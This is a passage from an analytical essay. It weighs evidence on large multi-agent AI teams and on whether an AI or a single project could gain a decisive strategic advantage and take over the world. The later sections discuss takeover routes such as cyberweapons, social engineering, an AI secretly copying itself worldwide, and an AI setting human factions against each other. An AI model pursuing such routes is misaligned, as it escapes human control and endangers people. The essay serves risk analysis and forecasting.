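Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and by their formula a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent seven. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four leaves each agent too little for reasoning. Companies have since run far larger teams with far larger budgets.

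In November 2026 Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team took 28.7 hours. The lead divided up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished.

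Anthropic's first formal proof of the theorem, in September, had taken dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The larger team was about nine times as fast, used a third as many tokens, and wrote a proof one seventh as long. It still had about 2 million tokens per agent, roughly 400 times what Kim and colleagues allowed a whole team. This larger budget probably explains why their limit of three or four agents didn't apply.

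OpenAI ran an even larger team in September, according to *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026). About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Formally verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026).

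Both runs show that very large teams of agents can coordinate well enough to finish hard projects. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because in Anthropic's early attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. But neither run had a control group, so neither shows how much the number of agents contributed.

Anthropic's second team was larger than its first, but it also had a newer model, different tools and no researcher to direct it. Anthropic also gave it 47 lemmas (smaller results that a proof builds on) that the first team had already proved. If those lemmas had taken two thirds of the tokens in September, reusing them would account for the whole saving. The agents also received a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem. Such a list already divides the problem into parts, which is much of a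 planner's job.

To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to run the same model as teams of one, ten, a hundred and a thousand agents, with the same starting material and number of tokens for each team. To measure the effect of the lemmas, it would have to repeat the run without them.

The Navier–Stokes run is even harder to interpret. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than its best public one at the time, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. It is unclear whether a hundred agents running that model would have found the proof in a month, or at all. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also allege that OpenAI benefited from their unpublished research, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem*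 (2026) reports. Buckmaster had entered drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and according to ClawBeat, OpenAI did not explicitly rule out that such data had helped train the model.

A comparison by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, comes closer to a controlled experiment. It gave the same software project to two large teams of agents, an older and a newer one, that used the same model but coordinated differently. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of the results, reports that the older team's agents made conflicting changes to the code more than 70,000 times, compared with fewer than 1,000 times for the newer team's. The older team also wrote 64,305 lines for the central part of the program, while the newer team wrote 9,908 and got the same working result.

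Two agents often built the same thing without knowing it. Cursor reduced this duplication by having the planning agents write down their decisions where others could read them. The thermostats connected by a wire had needed something similar, a rule about which room to heat first. In both cases the members already had the same goal, and the improvement came from better organization.

### Speed and ability

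Many copies of a model might be much faster than one copy without being able to solve harder problems. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If a thousand agents try once each, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. One agent trying a thousand times in a row would have the same chance, so the team's only advantage is that it finishes sooner. If the chance per attempt were one in a billion, a thousand agents trying once each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance.

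Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the evidence so far fits this picture. Adding agents can speed up work on many problems, but on harder problems the gains shrink quickly with each addition and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In one of his examples, AI token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments also need chips and time, so the limits of teamwork probably explain only part of this gap. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

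The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the size of the effect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Ord's finding that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore used half as many, and the team could finish in half the time. In general, a team with n times as many agents was worth about

n^λ

times as many tokens for a single agent. With ten times as many agents, the result was between 3 and 5, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the same rule held for 1,000 agents, they would be worth 27 to 125 times the tokens of one. That would be a very inefficient use of computing, but a single agent would have to run 27 to 125 times as long to do as well.

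Ord's figures support Naam's view that the main benefit is speed, but Ord draws a less sceptical conclusion. He had hoped that λ would be low enough to make an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI) less likely, but it apparently wasn't. Clark adds that returns could rise as people learn to make agents coordinate. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, replied that he wasn't sure how much the argument matters when the underlying models are improving steadily with or without teams.

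Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives reasons to expect a limit on how much adding agents can speed up research, though the limit can change. Some steps in research have to wait for the results of others. If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, 100 agents can finish it about 17 times as fast as one agent and 1,000 about 19.6 times as fast, but no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Better tools could shorten the sequence, for instance if an accurate simulator let a factory test many improvements at once. Trammell also expects AI researchers to coordinate more easily than human ones, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training. That might cause a single large increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together,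 though he expects a limit to remain.

Trammell proposes measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

The distinction between speed and ability matters less when there is a deadline. OpenAI's 10,000 agents put in up to 880,000 hours of work in total, which would take a single agent about a century. Even if one agent could in principle have found the same proof, that would be too long to wait.

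### Agreement among copies

The calculation with a thousand attempts treated them as independent. If all the copies have the same blind spot, a thousand of them may do no better than one. Trammell thinks this is a serious weakness of today's models, whose biases are highly correlated across copies. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

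De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (final version 2026, retitled *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*), studied how copies of a model influence one another. In each simulation, up to 1,000 agents running the same model started evenly divided between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others' current choices, and had it choose which option to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instructions to agree or follow the majority.

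For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose the first option followed one formula:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)].

Here m is the share of agents who favour the first option minus the share who favour the second, and β is what De Marzo and his co-authors call the "majority force". If 30 agents out of 50 favour the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent chooses that option 55% of the time, which is close to chance. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, which enlarges the majority and makes the next agent even more likely to choose it.

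Complete agreement also requires that hardly anyone leaves a large majority. When nearly all agents agree, the formula gives each of them a chance of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other option. In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is then N e^(−2β), which is below 1 only if

β > ½ ln N.

The majority force β has to exceed about 2 for 50 agents to reach agreement in a practical time, and about 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger force, but De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models the force weakens as the group grows. Together, these trends give each model a critical group size, beyond which agreement would take impractically long. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All these models date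 from 2024 or earlier, and the more capable ones generally had larger critical sizes.

De Marzo and colleagues also found a simpler source of agreement. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes" whatever the others chose. The researchers removed this effect by replacing the words with meaningless letters and swapping the letters at random. Nobody removes it in ordinary use, so copies may agree both because they start with the same bias and because they follow one another.

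Neither kind of agreement makes a decision correct. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a "collectively misaligned" state purely through conformity. He also cautioned that the result shows "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The options had no consequences, and agents could base their choices only on those of others. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixed group would have conformed less.

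Agreement is less reliable when it takes more than copying the majority. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents exchange messages in simultaneous rounds and try to settle on one number. The groups often failed to agree, even though no agent cared which number was chosen, and larger groups failed more often. Usually, time ran out or the discussion stalled. Simultaneous moves can prevent agreement even among agents who are eager to conform, because two agents who disagree will still disagree if each switches to the other's choice at the same moment.

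A designer could try to get independent judgments by combining different models. Kim and colleagues ran a small test of this on the web-browsing benchmark. Mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams without an orchestrator did 2 points better, mostly because of their strongest members. Different models may make different mistakes, but a team benefits from this only if it can tell which member is right.

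### Shared goals and checkable answers

In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each agent could work separately because a computer rejected any proof with a gap in it. A bad idea from one helper wasted time but couldn't corrupt the work of the other 998. The benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' study also have right answers, or at least clear tests of success. Few political or military plans can be checked this way, and a mistake may show only after it is too late to correct. A large team could probably check a cryptographic proof for errors much more reliably than it could judge whether a foreign government was bluffing.

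Nearly all these agents also had the same goal, because one operator had given it to them. Even the bidding agents in the artificial market worked for researchers who wanted the whole group to succeed. Control theorists call such groups teams. The experiments compared ways of organizing a team, so they are relevant to how an AI might run many copies of itself. The results give some reason to think that it could manage thousands of copies on work that is easy to divide.

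These experiments reveal very little about independent rivals. Berdoz and colleagues came closest when they added agents whose role was to disrupt the group, and found that even a few made agreement less likely. But these disrupters interfered from inside the discussion and had no resources or plans of their own. An AI's independent opponents could hide information, copy successful methods and run large teams themselves. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, announced their runs with thousands of agents about two months apart.

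## Arguments and models of a decisive strategic advantage

When several rivals can each run thousands of agents, a large team gives none of them much of an advantage. To take over the world, an AI or the people who control it would need a much larger lead over their rivals, and most of the debate is about whether anyone could gain one.

### Bostrom's four steps

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* has four steps. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, progress becomes very fast. Fast progress turns one project's small lead into a large one. With a large enough lead, that project can develop technology its rivals can't withstand. It then uses the technology to stop them and form a singleton.

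For the first step, Bostrom describes the growth of a system's intelligence, I, by

rate of growth of I = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a fixed number of human researchers do the work and recalcitrance stays constant, I grows by the same amount each year. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself starts to supply most of the effort. Optimization power then rises roughly in proportion to I, so growth becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance also doubles whenever I doubles, the two effects cancel and I grows by a constant amount again. The first step therefore requires both an AI that can do research and problems that get harder more slowly than the AI gets better at them.

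*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on this subject, lists three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

The second step depends on these speeds. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) explains that in Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The first project would probably finish a week-long takeoff before the second began, but a one-year lead would hardly matter if the takeoff lasted thirty years. Bostrom also lists other influences on the gap, such as how easily ideas spread and whether a government seizes the winnings.

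### What a lead is worth

A simple formula shows how much the speed matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every T months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T).

A six-month lead gives a ratio of 1.4 if capability doubles every year (T = 12) and 64 if it doubles every month (T = 1).

| Lead | T = 12 months | T = 6 | T = 3 | T = 1 |
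|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, as long as the lead in months stays the same.

The ratio is meaningful only if capability has a unit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which only their developers can run, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The formula then gives a ratio of 2^0.8, or 1.74, so if an open model could handle eight-hour tasks, the best closed one could handle tasks of about 14 hours. Nobody knows how to convert such a ratio into military or economic power. The lead in this example could be very important if some crucial job takes 12 hours, but unimportant if the job takes two hours,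 which both models could handle, or two months, which neither could.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used similar reasoning in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to argue that a decisive advantage doesn't require a fast takeoff. He was answering people who thought it unrealistic that a single project would race ahead. He suggested that during the Industrial Revolution and afterwards, a technological lead of 30 years was enough to dominate rivals. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

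In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew part of the argument, the assumption that a project could keep its lead in months while the whole field sped up. He compared the projects to two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance hardly grows, and the second car, now faster, covers it in much less than three seconds.

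How much a speedup widens the leader's advantage depends on whether discoveries are public. Suppose capability doubles once a year and the leader is six months ahead, which is half a doubling. Progress then becomes twelve times as fast, so capability doubles every month. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the follower still reaches every milestone six months after the leader. Once both have sped up, six months is six doublings, so the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower. If every discovery is public, both projects speed up at the same time and the leader stays half a doubling ahead, which the follower can now cover in two weeks.

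In an intermediate case, the follower has only the public discoveries, while the leader gets a tenth of its progress from its own secrets. After ten months the leader has gained ten doublings and the follower nine. The gap has grown to one and a half doublings, so the ratio has doubled from 1.4 to 2.8, yet the follower is less than two months behind.

The second step of Bostrom's argument therefore depends on who makes the progress as well as how fast it happens. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if a single company did a large share of the important research. He guessed that a 30% share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

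### Leads and research speed in 2026

The published leads are short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best public models from closed developers. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

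On this measure, the leader among public models was at most 93 days ahead of its nearest competitor, since other companies' closed models may be closer to it than Kimi is. If capability doubled every 5.5 months, a 93-day lead would make the leader about 1.5 times as capable as that competitor.

Leads may be longer in fields that matter more in a conflict. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a gap about twice as long for hacking and related skills. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a takeover would probably begin with a private model.

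The lag shows no clear trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) was 64. But under the formula, a constant lag becomes a larger ratio if progress accelerates, and progress has apparently accelerated at one company.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to interview employees and examine internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time.

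Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave one possible explanation that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent improvement look faster than it was.

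Anthropic's statements are consistent with METR's main estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

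Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew similar conclusions for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

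The group has been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their new forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate, so the two aren't independent evidence.

These reports support the first step of Bostrom's argument much better than they did a year ago, though a doubling of speed is far from a takeoff in days. They give less support to the second step. Acceleration at one company widens its lead only if its competitors don't accelerate too, and theft could remove the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

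### How innovations spread

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that useful innovations are mostly small, numerous and quick to spread. A firm with a better method sells it, competitors copy it, and employees take it to their next jobs. On his view, a project could pull far ahead only if a single insight made an enormous difference. Grace quotes him as saying that in his nine years as an AI researcher, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. That experience ended in the 1990s, before today's methods, but open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading closed models, which fits his view.

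Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quantifies the objection in a contribution to Grace's article. A small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for its size. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to compete with everyone else, and even that would give it only a modest share of world output. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold jump for the same effect.

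Christiano also describes an exception to his own objection. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thinks this is unlikely, because others would probably see the change coming and invest. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano finds a decisive advantage plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo replies that a company might not have to fight its government, since it could take control of the government through lobbying and other political influence.

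Even an AI that did most of the world's work might not act as a single agent. Grace points out that different owners could control its copies, as they do with most technologies. Similarly, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects AI to consist of many services, each for a limited task, with some doing parts of AI research. Progress could then become very fast without any single agent that had its own goals. The large teams of agents that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026 partly support this view, because they divided research into small tasks. But one company directed each team towards one goal, so a collection of services doesn't guarantee that power is spread out.

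Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), emphasize the time between an invention and its widespread use. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because hospitals, factories and governments have to change how they work before AI affects them much, and these institutions change slowly. They also object to equating intelligence with power, since an AI needs access and resources to influence events.

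This is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals, but a developer that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for anyone else. METR's figures suggest that AI changed the work at Anthropic within a year or two. A developer could also keep its best model for itself. Grace asks whether successful projects would sell or hoard their products and suspects that the better choice will be obvious at the time. The lone inventor of writing, for example, would have gained little by keeping it secret.

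### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also come to dominate through economic growth, without a weapon or a sudden jump. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, considers this possibility in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If all economies grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But with AI that can do the work of researchers and labourers, a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one.

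Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. One country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40. By the time the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, to 6,000, the others have about tripled theirs, to 118. The leader's share of world output has risen from 60% to 98%. This toy model assumes that the others can't copy the leader's technology, invest in its industries or withhold materials. If they can, the shares change much less.

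Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could turn into a world government almost by default. The project would decide whom its systems obey. If those systems quickly led to superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop others from catching up. It might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

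According to Forethought, whether a project can gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it continues, and how little the project needs from outsiders. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its government starts with far more force and can take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or cut off parts for making chips. A coalition of countries would be harder to stop, since it could include the entire chip supply chain. If it succeeded, it would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

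### Defeating retaliation

At some point a dominant economy or a superior intelligence has to prevail over opponents who resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that a superintelligence would win even though nobody can predict how. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. The comparison is fair about skill, but chess players start with equal forces and chance plays no part in the game, while an AI might start with few resources against opponents who can switch off its power supply. The two sides disagree about how much skill can make up for such a handicap.

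To make the claim easier to examine, Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists routes that might each be sufficient: a disarming first strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and unknown unknowns. Pimpale expects the first dangerous technologies to be ones people already consider possible, and expects an actor that wants to dominate to use the first method that works, in case a competitor catches up.

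Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another because each could strike back after an attack. By the same reasoning, each route leads to a decisive advantage only if it removes the victim's ability or willingness to retaliate, or keeps retaliation from harming the attacker.

The first of these is very demanding. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each one. On average, 30 survive. At 99.9%, there is still a 45% chance that at least one survives, if the outcome for each warhead is independent. A single flaw in the command system could disable all the warheads at once, but Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that countries can isolate those systems from outside networks, and doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole arsenal before its owners noticed.

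A threat that would deter a government, such as the loss of a city, might not deter an AI acting for itself. But an AI that depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them would have much to lose in a nuclear war, so deterrence would probably work on it until it could maintain its own hardware.

The two cases also differ in what counts as success. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Modern countries haven't even established friendly contact with the few people on North Sentinel Island, at least not by means they find morally acceptable. These examples are good evidence that a state with scruples needs an enormous advantage to impose its values. They are weaker evidence about an AI that doesn't care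 about the people in its way, and Mateusz accepts that such an AI might take over even if no country could use AI to dominate the others.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals who expect to lose a contest later have a reason to act early. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so democracies must get there first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other countries would attack the leader's data centres, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

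Delaney breaks this argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that, if China expects this, it sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down. Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about 25%.

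The estimates are personal judgments, based on reasons for and against sabotage. Data centres are large, few and easy to damage. But an attack on another nuclear power's territory could start a war, and no clear line separates ordinary AI research from research that threatens a rival's survival. China might also prefer to copy American models. If progress takes days, the rival may not notice until too late, and if it takes decades, nobody gains a decisive lead and there is nothing to prevent. Sabotage is therefore most likely to matter when the takeoff lasts months or years, which is the speed the 2026 evidence suggests.

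Deterrence by sabotage needs a visible target, so it could work against a national project with huge data centres but would be much less useful against an AI that had secretly copied itself to computers around the world.

### Tests and permissions

Even without opposition, new technology takes time to develop. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through hypotheses that an agent has to test one at a time. With probability β, the agent picks the most promising hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of testing a useful one is

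β + (1 − β)r.

If a superintelligence has β = 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has β = 0.1, the superintelligence makes discoveries 1.7 times as fast when half the hypotheses are useful, 4.8 times as fast when one in ten is, and 8.3 times as fast when one in a hundred is. The advantage cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, however hard the problem is.

Luuk's simulations add the time that tests take. In the digital version, an agent with perfect judgment needed 9.4 units of time. When each test took 100 times as long, as an experiment with physical materials might, even this agent needed 902. Some simulations also required authorization for certain steps. In the digital version, this reduced the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8, because both had to wait equally long. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another 86, a 32-day wait for permits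 brings their totals to 42 and 118.

The ceiling of 9 depends on the chosen values of β. If an ordinary researcher had a β of 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out competition between projects and the reuse of earlier results. An agent with a hundred laboratories could also run a hundred tests at once. The finding that better judgment can't shorten a necessary experiment is more robust.

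That finding is strong evidence against a takeover within days by means of new physical technology, but weaker evidence against a takeover within years, because rivals' experiments take just as long. In the simulation with slow physical tests and no permits, the superintelligence was still 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary researcher. Permits reduce this advantage, but only for an agent that has to obey them. A government could exempt its own project, and an AI that broke into a laboratory would ignore permits. Luuk accepts that purely digital attacks avoid most of these delays, and recommends that critical systems require a physical key or the approval of several people.

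### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This four-year lead in the most powerful weapon yet built did not produce a singleton.

One explanation is that the advantage wasn't decisive. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. In the discussion of Grace's article, one reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. It could have responded to the destruction of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. The lead also wasn't self-reinforcing, since owning bombs did little to speed up American research and didn't slow the Soviet project, which had help from spies.

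The other explanation is that American leaders were unwilling to use the advantage. Pimpale describes how senior officers advocated a preventive war while the Soviet Union still had no practical way to strike back, a period that lasted into the 1950s. The idea never went beyond a planning exercise. President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". In 1946 the United States did propose an international authority over nuclear technology, known as the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it because other countries would have outvoted it. Such an authority might have been a first step towards a singleton by agreement.

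Both explanations are probably partly right, and they have different implications for AI. If there were too few bombs, the case shows that a long lead in one technology may not be enough. If restraint was the main reason, the case is less reassuring, because Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage.

Bostrom reasons that an AI might accept risks that a government would refuse. Suppose an attack has an even chance of bringing control of the world and otherwise ends in the attacker's destruction. A government that is already fairly secure would refuse, since control is probably not worth twice as much to it as survival. An AI whose goals needed vast resources might value control a thousand times as much as its present position and accept. An AI might have Eisenhower's restraint if its developers succeeded in giving it human values,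 but Bostrom is worried about a takeover by an AI that lacks those values.

### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires seem to be evidence for the other side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Both empires had millions of people, so the attackers didn't need anything like Christiano's share of world output.

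But the Spaniards didn't win alone. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule fought in the final siege, and Cortés had also received Spanish reinforcements. Smallpox had killed a large part of the capital's population the year before. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war over the succession had weakened the Inca state before Pizarro arrived. The Spaniards' steel, horses and ships would probably not have been enough against united and healthy opponents.

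The cases are also selected for their success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose troops had joined Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile held out against Spain for centuries. Neither of the successful conquests produced a singleton, because Spain's European rivals had much the same technology and soon built empires of their own.

Kokotajlo replied in a comment on Grace's article that an AI would have local allies too. A takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advised one side and ended up in charge. This seems more plausible than a war of robots against a united humanity, and it would let an AI win with a smaller lead than the productivity figures suggest. People would have to help an ally they didn't understand, as the Tlaxcalans did. But the Tlaxcalans had never heard of the Spaniards before 1519,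 whereas people today have many warnings about AI, and the factions that an AI tried to set against each other could consult their own AI systems.

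## Which steps of a takeover the limits affect

A world takeover, by an AI or anyone else, broadly has four steps: an agent gains a lead, overcomes the rivals who resist, prevents new rivals from appearing, and runs the world afterwards. The formal limits affect some of these steps much more than others. For example, an agent that would be very bad at planning the world's economy might still be able to stop anyone from challenging it.

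| Step | Limits that matter most | Do rivals face them too? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining a lead | Research steps that have to wait for one another, losses in large teams | Yes, but the larger project loses more |
| Overcoming rivals | Poor long-range forecasts, opponents who adapt, delay in very fast exchanges | Yes |
| Preventing new rivals | Gaps in detection | No, a rival has to escape notice only once |
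| Running the world | Local knowledge, hard planning problems, mistakes that all copies share | No rivals are left to do better |

### Limits that slow everyone down

A contest depends on relative performance, so a limit that slows everyone down doesn't necessarily help the weaker side. Suppose an AI needs 1 day to answer a move and its opponents need 10. If the world's complexity doubles both times, they become 2 and 20 days, and the AI is still ten times as fast. If both sides instead have to wait an extra 9 days for deliveries, the times become 10 and 19 days, and the AI is slightly less than twice as fast. If no method can take less than 5 days, the times become 5 and 10 days, and the AI is twice as fast.

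A limit that applies to both sides protects the weaker one if it adds the same delay to each, or if it is a ceiling that the stronger side has already reached. It gives no protection if it reduces both sides' performance by the same proportion. A sceptic who argues that a limit makes a takeover harder therefore has to show that it narrows the gap between the two sides.

### Gaining a lead

Some limits on research narrow the gap between a large project and a smaller rival. Large teams of agents lose effort to messages, duplicated work and waiting for earlier steps to finish, so a project with ten times as many agents as its rival gets much less than ten times as much done.

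These limits reduce the value of having more computers than a rival. They reduce the value of better agents or a secret method much less, because a project can gain from those without enlarging its team.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman describe a possible limit on self-improvement. The performance of AI systems seems to follow "scaling laws", which relate it to the amount of data and computing. If data and computing matter far more than clever software, an AI can improve mainly by acquiring more chips, which rivals can see and perhaps block. This would weaken the old worry that an AI could improve without end on the same hardware by rewriting its own code.

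However, a scaling law describes what one method achieves with a given amount of computing. A better method can achieve more with the same chips, so the law limits self-improvement only to the extent that better methods are hard to find. The law is probably a good reason to doubt unlimited improvement overnight, but not to doubt that one project could gain a large lead over several years.

### Planning in a chaotic world

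Barak and Edelman's main argument concerns the contest between an AI and humans. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they argue that such an AI would face humans with powerful AI tools of their own.

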